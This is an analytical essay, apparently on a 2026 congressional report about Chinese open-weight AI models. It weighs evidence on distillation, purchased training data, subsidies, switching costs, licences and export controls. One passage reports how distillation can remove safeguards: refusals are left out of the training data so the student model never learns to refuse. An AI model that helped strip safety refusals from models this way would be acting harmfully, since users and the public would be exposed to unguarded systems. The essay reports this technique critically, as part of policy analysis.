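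Even so, this is a large change. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, while Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 56.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.7. The committees' claim that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model was reasonable when they made it, but Ergo now competes with the large Chinese models on price and comes close on performance. It is less of a substitute for the small ones, because it handles only text and its 626 gigabytes of weights are too large for a company that wants a compact model for one narrow job. Buyers may also find it hard to run on other chips at first, because Amazon optimised it for its own, as Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) notes.

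### Why American developers released so few

American companies were not always behind in open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 came closer to the closed leaders at its release than Kimi K3 did two years later. But the American developers with the strongest models had the most to lose by publishing them. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* explains that the model is the product for a few leading laboratories and a cost or component for everyone else. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, any host could sell access to it without having paid for the training.

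Baidu's chief executive had argued publicly for closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, after rivals' open models had succeeded. According to The Decoder, competition forced the change. Stanford HAI says it is uncertain whether the business models of Chinese developers that release open models are viable in the long term.

Cloud and chip companies have a better reason to give models away. Fried points out that Amazon can publish Ergo and still earn money by running it, and Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on. But a competitive model takes time to build, and Amazon began work on the "production line" behind Ergo only about 11 months before the release. By December, Fried listed Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups Arcee AI and Reflection as American suppliers of open-weight models, though all their models trailed the best closed ones.

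Legal risk may also discourage American developers from publishing model weights, since they cannot recall weights that somebody later misuses. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American releases, but commercial interest explains more of the shortage of American open models. Meta published Llama under the same laws, and the developers that kept their best models closed were also those that made their money by selling access.

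### The case for cheap models

The savings from Chinese models go to American companies and their customers, although the committees treat the spread of these models as a danger. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights increase competition among developers, clouds and applications, which lowers costs and spreads the benefits of AI. The letter also says that customers avoid being tied to a single provider. A start-up that could not afford a closed model may be able to build its product on an open one, and a company that prefers closed models is in a stronger position to negotiate the price.

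The companies behind the letter have a stake in the dispute. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and computing that customers need whichever model they choose, so cheaper models can increase their sales. Foundation Capital concedes that everyone in the dispute is self-interested, but argues that these companies' interests happen to match those of buyers. The leading laboratories' interests conflict with those of buyers. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the laboratories' profit margins, which could also leave American developers with less money for research.

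The letter defends open weights in general, and most of the benefits it describes would remain if American companies switched to equally good American models. But Chinese competition may have helped bring about such models. Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, told Fried that Amazon saw a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation, in a market where many of the leading ones were Chinese.

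## How much Chinese progress rests on copying American models

The committees argue in their third finding that Chinese developers owe much of their models' performance to American models and to training data from American firms. Chinese developers have certainly trained models on the answers of American systems, often against the wishes of the companies that run those systems. It is much harder to tell how good the Chinese models would be without those answers.

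### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model on the output of a stronger one. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a typical case in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it replies, and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, for a total of 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the examples to make it more likely to write answers like o1's. The case comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne and based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

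Developers filter the answers because a student model learns the teacher model's mistakes as readily as its successes. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do much of the filtering by comparing the final number with a known solution, or running the code, and discarding whatever fails. In other subjects, a judge has to assess the answers. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

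The teacher model can also rank several of the student model's answers to a question, and further training makes the student favour the kind that ranked highest. According to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), OpenAI told the Select Committee in February 2026 that attackers now use its models in roughly this way, to filter data and stand in for human graders. Mahmood's paper is testimony to the committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda.

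Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the answers, such as laying out a proof, breaking a programming job into steps or writing in a particular style. A few thousand examples can be enough if the student model's earlier training covered the subject. Distillation is a poor way to pass on broad knowledge, because the teacher model's answers cover only what the student's developers asked about. A student can also copy the teacher's confident style without gaining its ability, and then fail on problems unlike its training examples. Developers of closed models often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which leaves less material for training a student. Developers also can't work out the teacher's internal design from its answers.

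Distillation is routine when the owner of the original model permits it. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run, as DeepSeek did with R1. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids this without permission. A Chinese laboratory that ignores these terms breaks a contract, but AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is not illegal. Opening accounts under false names raises separate legal questions.

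### What American laboratories and officials allege

The laboratories made the first detailed accusations of 2026. In February Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Mahmood, the Shanghai company MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Lawfare reports that Google described a much smaller attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Anthropic's total is about 1,500 times the number of examples in the Shanghai Jiao Tong project.

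An American laboratory can see how often an account sends prompts and whether thousands of those prompts follow the same pattern, but it can't see what the account's owner does with the answers. Some Chinese traffic is also ordinary use, such as a programmer in Beijing asking Claude to fix a bug, which may break Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited six Chinese laboratories in the spring, found their developers devoted to Claude even though they are barred from using it, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), in *Lambert*.

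Officials took up the accusation in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) reported that China extracts American capabilities "through industrial-scale fraud". A week later Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar charge in the memorandum that the committees cited when they opened their inquiry. He wrote that copying campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports.

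The memorandum also warns that distillation lets developers strip out safeguards. A developer can do this by leaving the teacher model's refusals out of the training examples, so that the student model does not learn to refuse.

Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot came next, in July. The fullest official account followed on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which they call Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They said the companies got around limits on Chinese users by going through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and spread their requests across many providers so that none would notice. They also added to the case against Moonshot, saying it had used "significant" data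 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this, which is a weaker charge than saying it directed the activity. The public evidence fits the weaker charge. Reuters found Chinese government documents encouraging distillation, but none instructing companies to distil American models.

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. If that is true, the committees understated distillation's role when they wrote that Chinese developers owe "much" of their apparent progress to it.

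### Checking the September advisory

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least nine of the twelve American models came out after R1. The table compares the American models' release dates with those of DeepSeek's later releases, allowing about four weeks to collect a model's answers and train on them.

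| American model on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek model that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano) | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
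| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The March and May updates kept the names V3 and R1 and fall within the agencies' dates, so they could account for part of the mismatch, namely Claude 3.7, the two Gemini previews and the two small GPT models. The other five models could only have helped train V3.1 or V3.2. The agencies probably counted V3.1 and V3.2 as versions of V3 and gave too early an end date for the campaign.

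This leaves little support for the claim about the original R1 and V3, the models that made DeepSeek famous. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly one small model existed early enough to help train them. OpenAI's o1 would have been the obvious model to copy for a reasoning model in late 2024, but the agencies do not list it. They list nine kinds of skill that DeepSeek extracted, including legal work and creative writing, but not mathematics, for which R1 was best known.

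The advisory contains other slips. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, though a later version of M2 could have used it. Their list for Moonshot includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence does not forbid training on its output. These slips are a reason to doubt that the agencies checked the lists carefully, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

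Readers can't check much else, because for DeepSeek and Moonshot the agencies give the models, rough dates and skills involved, but no request logs and no count of accounts or tokens. They may have good reason to withhold these details, which would show the companies how to avoid detection. The agencies may also have relied on the American laboratories' own records, in which case their agreement with the laboratories is not independent confirmation.

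The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the sharpest line in the advisory, since the figure had convinced markets that a leading model could be built cheaply. DeepSeek had already explained in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Paying for the distilled data would have added little, since ten billion tokens at $10 per million cost $100,000. The agencies' objection is strong only if the true cost includes what American companies spent to build the models that produced the data.

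The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development, but scale can't settle the question. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that amount. The percentage may understate their importance, because the last stages of training use far less data and strongly affect how well a model performs. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would be a better test, but only the Chinese developers have what they would need to run it.

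Chinese researchers' publications are stronger evidence that the practice is common, because the researchers had no motive to invent it. Besides the university and Alibaba papers, Reuters found a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). But a paper about a small research model is weak evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

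### Training data from American firms

Chinese developers also buy training material from American companies, which is separate from distillation. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI hire specialists to write worked examples and build reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what succeeded. The model learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, each spent five to ten days building simulated firms for one Mercor project.

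Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, in a story the newsletter Roko's Basilisk dates to 5 August. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the estimate and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The figure is therefore hearsay, though from people in the trade who were well placed to hear it. A month after the Forbes story, Dagher gave the figure as "over $500 million".

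Even if the estimate is right, it averages about $83 million a year per laboratory. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan. The trade also seems to matter little to at least one seller. An American data company got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, according to People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a commentary from the state-run Global Times. But a laboratory can gain a lot from a modest purchase if it cannot get the same material at home.

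The evidence that such sales take place is better than the evidence for their total value. On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine data companies in connection with work for Chinese laboratories, though the evidence varied by company. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold programming environments to Alibaba. Mercor has published results for a Qwen model that it trained on 1,928 tasks. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor was advertising its own product and did not say that Alibaba had bought anything. Still, if the result is typical, fewer than 2,000 well-made tasks can improve a model considerably.

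Distilled and purchased data can overlap. Dagher reports that data firms now use leading AI models to write material and judge other models' attempts, and that Mercor's chief executive recently confirmed the company spends more on tokens than on its employees. A Chinese laboratory that buys such material may therefore be training on American models' output without sending them a prompt. The founders of two rival firms, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor's sales to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and win more clients there, including Chinese model developers.

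### How much distillation explains

US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that collecting output from leading models could sometimes amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitment.

A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and Reuters reported no measurements from either side.

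DeepSeek has denied one of the main accusations. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model, V3, had learned from web pages, some of which would contain text written by AI. Training on that text could explain why V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as a sign of substantial distillation. By 2024 the web contained many of ChatGPT's answers, and a model can pick up the name from them without its developer prompting OpenAI's models.

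Mahmood also thinks DeepSeek's first campaign probably involved a few accounts and a few thousand samples. That is hard to reconcile with the "extensive" distillation the September advisory described, although later campaigns were clearly much larger.

Mahmood's most interesting argument is that independent innovation is highly unlikely to have kept the best Chinese models a steady few months behind the best American ones. Distillation would produce such a lag, because developers can't train on a model's outputs until that model is available. But one would also expect a steady lag from developers who have fewer chips, read American research and buy some of the same training data. Epoch AI, the research group Mahmood cites for the lag, found that it has averaged seven months since 2023, while the agencies date the distillation campaigns only from late 2024. The lag therefore predates any campaign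 shown so far. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

Chan told the same hearing that distillation campaigns are serious and that the United States should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. Among other reasons, Chan said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations, which American researchers recognise as such. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, that needs less computation, and Zhipu and other laboratories have since adopted it. Moonshot devised its own method for handling texts of up to a million tokens with much less memory. The companies could not have copied these designs from Claude's or GPT's answers. Chan also lists smuggled chips and computing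 power rented abroad among the likely reasons that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones.

Purchased data is another possible explanation for the progress of some of these models. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in January that environments from Surge AI had "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6, as Dagher reports. The agencies trace Kimi K2 to data from GPT-4o. Both could be right, since developers combine many kinds of data, but the more the environments contributed, the weaker the case that distillation is the core of the model.

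Chinese laboratories may use both distillation and purchased data to make up for a weak domestic data industry. Dagher cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which finds that the industry is so immature that laboratories resort to harvesting American models' output. This also saves their scarce computing power for other uses. Lambert likewise found almost no American-style data industry in China, and reported that the laboratories tend to build their own training material. Distillation is a cheap substitute for some of that work. Ten billion tokens at $10 per million would cost $100,000, while an American laboratory pays about $300,000 for one detailed copy of an office messaging program.

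The evidence best supports the view that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up faster, above all in skills such as programming, where they can automatically check the American model's answers and discard the bad ones. The evidence does not show that distillation is the main reason they are close behind. If American laboratories stopped it completely, Chinese developers would probably take longer to match each new American model, but they would still have their own designs and researchers, the models they have already trained, and whatever data American firms were still willing to sell them.

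## How free models could create dependence on China

The committees' fourth finding is about what happens after an American company adopts a Chinese model. In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee say state support allows Chinese developers to run at a loss and offer models at prices that American rivals struggle to match. In their account, the low prices win users, who build products around the models, and the terms tighten once leaving has become expensive. The evidence is fairly good for state support and tightening terms, but much weaker for the claim that users will be unable to leave.

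### What Beijing says it wants

The chairmen write that the State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The phrase probably comes from its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which also encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. Chinese officials are open about this aim. In July, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presented Moonshot's Kimi K3 and similar models as affordable AI for poorer countries, and accused Western developers of creating an oligopoly. A week after the committees released their report, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), in the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, celebrated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

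A government can want influence abroad without planning to make other countries dependent on it. For evidence of such a plan, the chairmen rely on researchers at a state academy, who described an approach that combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". "Stickiness" means that customers find a product hard to leave, so some people in Chinese state institutions clearly think about lock-in. But the researchers weren't instructing companies, and they may have been describing what they saw developers already doing.

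The order of events suggests that Chinese companies adopted open weights before the government promoted them. Alibaba began releasing Qwen's weights in 2023, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the AI Plus plan. Beijing's 2021 five-year plan had endorsed open-source software in general, but the government seems to have embraced open-weight AI as an export only after Chinese companies showed that foreigners wanted it.

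### Who pays for the free models

The chairmen list three kinds of state support: investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. There are public examples of each. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in January 2025. Two months later, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that companies could spend on computing.

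Zhipu needed the money. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, it lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024, more than nine times its revenue of 312 million. At that rate, 1 billion yuan would cover about four months of losses. Such losses are common in the industry, and OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in the same year.

Private investors have also invested heavily. Zhipu's listing in January 2026 raised about $560 million, roughly four times as much as the round with the Hangzhou funds. DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that in October the company was raising at least $12 billion with the backing of the Chinese internet company Tencent. That round would be larger than the whole national fund. State support matters a good deal to some developers, but it doesn't explain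 how the industry as a whole can afford to give models away.

Chinese subsidies also have less effect on what American users pay than the chairmen imply. They can help pay for training a model and can lower the price of a Chinese developer's own API. But once the weights are public, the cost of running the model in the United States doesn't depend on who paid for the training. Airbnb, for example, pays an American provider to run Qwen, and computing vouchers from Shanghai don't lower that provider's electricity bill.

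Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition. A company that prices below cost to drive out rivals normally plans to recover its losses by raising prices later. Open weights make that difficult because the developer's old models remain available for free. If Alibaba charged a high price for a new Qwen model, it would have to persuade customers that the improvement over the one they already had was worth the money. American rivals can also come back, as Amazon did with Ergo.

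### What it takes to switch

If the furniture retailer stopped using Qwen, it would have to choose another base model and fine-tune it on the same past replies. Its engineers would then rewrite the instructions they had written for Qwen, check the new drafts against old complaints, and perhaps run both models side by side for a few weeks. The fine-tuned Qwen weights would be useless to the retailer, but it would keep the customer replies, the test cases and the software around the model, which are often the expensive parts.

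The best available evidence on how long it takes to replace a model is DoorDash's estimate of up to six months for one model and almost no time for most others. According to IANS, the slow one is embedded in a larger system. The difference is plausible because an engineer can often switch models for a simple task, such as sorting messages, by changing the model's name in a line of code. In a larger system, other programs may depend on the exact form of the model's answers, and each of those programs has to be tested again.

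Even the slow case looks affordable for a company like DoorDash. Ten engineers working on the replacement for the full six months, at $400,000 a year each, would cost $2 million. DoorDash had revenue of more than $10 billion in 2024.

DoorDash had a reason to give low figures, since it was answering politicians who disapproved of its choice. It also has more engineers than most companies. A hospital that bought a scheduling program with Qwen inside would have to wait for the seller to replace the model. Anysphere made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. It would have to repeat much of that training to move to an American base model, but it can also keep the model it has.

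### Licences for large users

A developer can attach conditions to weights when it releases them. The chairmen write that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and they see this as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to make money from their models. They do not name the licences in that passage or say how large a user must be before it has to negotiate. Some earlier licences had similar conditions.

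| Model | Who is affected | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, July 2024) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Ask Meta for a licence |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, September 2024) | Products with over 100 million monthly users | Ask Alibaba for a licence |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, April 2025) | Nobody | No duty to negotiate at any size |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently |

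Alibaba dropped its threshold when it released Qwen3, so Chinese terms have not become steadily stricter. Such clauses are not unique to China, since Meta used one too. They are a common way to give software to small users while keeping the option to charge large ones.

Cursor shows how a clause like this can work. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, well above Moonshot's threshold. Yet it launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Moonshot said afterwards that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership, so the companies may have agreed on other terms. Under Moonshot's standard condition, Anysphere would have owed no fee but would have had to make the disclosure that the committees now want from every seller.

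Restrictions on hosting companies, which sell access to models, could matter more than restrictions on users such as Airbnb. According to Xinhua, Moonshot said developers could download, run and adapt Kimi K3 for "internal research or end-user product creation", which does not obviously cover hosting. If a model's maker can refuse hosting companies or charge them a fee, competition between them no longer pushes the price down to the running cost, and even their smallest customers pay more.

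New licence terms normally apply only to new versions of a model. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that irrevocably permits people to use and modify the work if they follow a few simple conditions.

### Limits on overseas access

The Chinese government can also restrict future releases, even if the developers object. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June and early July 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the limits might cover only future models.

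OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that regulators discussed stopping foreigners from downloading weights while still letting them use the models as a service, which fits the committees' argument well. Under such a rule, an American company that wanted the latest Qwen would have to send its requests to Alibaba and pay for them. It would lose the protection that Airbnb gets from running the model in the United States.

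Beijing's proposal, published on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems. Few American companies are likely to be using these models or agents.

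The draft's treatment of ordinary models is more important for them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, websites and apps. Regulators discussed the same distinction in the summer. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the controls, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write malicious software on their own.

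The proposal had not stopped open releases by early December. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, while the final rules are pending. Within six days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open model so far.

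Some analysts still expect China to close its best models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, wrote on 1 October that the most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable (Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*). Chinese legal experts had proposed similar limits in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Beijing could use simplified licensing to let nearly everything through or to hold back a few models that worry it, and the draft alone doesn't show which it will do.

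If China allowed no more open releases after Kimi K3.1 Pro, American companies could keep using that model, but it would fall further behind the closed leaders. It was about three months behind in early December, and after another year without a successor it would be about 15 months behind. Companies could replace it sooner than that, because Amazon's Ergo trails Kimi by only about three months. If American open models kept improving at a similar rate, they would reach Kimi's level in roughly three months and then pass it.

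That estimate depends on American developers continuing to publish weights, and Amazon could stop. It also has little bearing on the small Qwen models that many companies prefer, because Ergo is no substitute for them. Still, a cut-off would mean slower progress and some work to switch models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* sensibly advises businesses to stop assuming that every future Chinese model will have downloadable weights and to keep a backup provider.

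CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI creates structural dependence and gives Beijing leverage. Leverage depends on how much a threat would hurt, and a threat to withhold next year's model would hurt a company much less than a threat to switch off the one it uses today. Users of closed models can lose access to the model they are using, even when it is American. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. The shutdown would not have affected a company running Qwen on its own servers.

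### The comparison with Huawei, ZTE and DJI

The chairmen support their warning with the examples of three Chinese hardware companies, Huawei, ZTE and DJI. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. In 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to remove it, and at the end of 2024 it added about $3 billion. DJI's inexpensive drones similarly spread among police departments, farmers and power companies before the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

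The comparison describes well how the products spread. A buyer who sees a good product at a low price has little reason to consider national security, and each small purchase looks harmless. The U.S. government was slow to respond in both cases, although it had been warned.

The comparison with Huawei works less well for the cost of removal. A carrier that removes Huawei equipment has to buy new radios and send crews up its towers while keeping its customers connected, whereas a company that removes Qwen has to delete some files and pay engineers to fit another model. At the $2 million assumed above for a difficult replacement, 2,500 replacements would cost as much as the $5 billion programme, and most would be much cheaper.

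The chairmen are right that finding the models is the harder problem. A company may not know which of its software uses Chinese models, whereas a telecom carrier knows what equipment is on its towers. If Congress ordered companies to remove Chinese models, they might spend more on finding them than on replacing them.

The three cases also don't illustrate the trap that the chairmen fear, and they offer little evidence about how Chinese suppliers treat customers who depend on them. Neither Huawei nor ZTE drew in American carriers with low prices and then raised them, and Beijing did not cut off the carriers' supply. The large bills came because the US government decided that the equipment was too dangerous to keep. An American ban is likewise the most likely reason that DoorDash would have to replace all its Chinese models at once. The precedents therefore support deciding early whether the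 models are safe, since a late decision would cost more.

### Military ties

The chairmen write that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing". Some of their evidence comes from military procurement. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five procurement records from the committees' report that show China's armed forces asking for commercial models by name.

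| Date | Project | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Writing software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | Cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems | DeepSeek |

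The cyber range is the most worrying project, because the notice called for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". These records are good evidence of what the Chinese military wanted to buy, but they don't show that it used the models in an operation. The committees did not identify a case in which it had used DeepSeek that way.

They also do not show that the developers helped. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can download DeepSeek's weights without telling the developer, just as Airbnb can download Qwen's. The May project required the models to run entirely on an isolated network, where the developer could not monitor or control them. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes the use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but nobody takes this as a sign that those companies work for the PLA. A developer's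 contract to adapt or maintain a model for a military customer would be much stronger evidence.

The committees' allegation about Zhipu comes closer to that. They report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not confirmed well enough for a firmer judgement. The committees do not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been customers asking for a demonstration, or planning joint work on the cyber abilities for which Zhipu's newest model is known.

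Zhipu's GLM appears only in the oldest of the five procurement notices, so they do little to confirm the alleged channel. The US Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company but doesn't stop Americans from using its models.

A developer's ties to the Chinese military add little to the argument about dependence, because Beijing can restrict a model's export through the Ministry of Commerce with or without them. The ties matter more to a company deciding whether to install the next version of GLM, because it has to trust that nobody tampered with the training.

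### The commercial case for openness

Chinese developers may also give their models away because they are short of chips. In an April report, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China still could not make advanced AI chips at the scale or quality it needs, and so depended on foreign cloud computing. A company that sells a closed model has to answer every customer's requests on chips it owns or rents. If Moonshot publishes the weights instead, Fireworks AI and other American hosts can serve American customers on American chips, and Moonshot can save its own chips for training.

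Releasing open weights also helps Chinese developers reach companies that distrust them. Many American companies would refuse to send customers' complaints to a server in Beijing, however low the price, but some will run a Chinese model on their own machines. The developer earns nothing directly from these companies, but it gains a reputation that helps it recruit researchers, raise money and sell its API to less worried customers. Outside engineers also find faults in its models and write software that makes them run faster.

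The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, although wary of Chinese AI, describes similar benefits. It found that the open ecosystem lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its limited computing power, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. It also stresses that factories and logistics networks in China that use AI produce data that developers can feed back into their models. Those gains would continue even if every American company stopped using Qwen, and Airbnb contributes nothing to them as long as its data stays on American servers.

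Both explanations can be true. A company may publish its weights because it lacks chips, while the government encourages this because it wants influence. Under either explanation, a developer that obtained plenty of chips or built a clearly superior model would have good commercial reasons to close its models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu already keep some of theirs closed.

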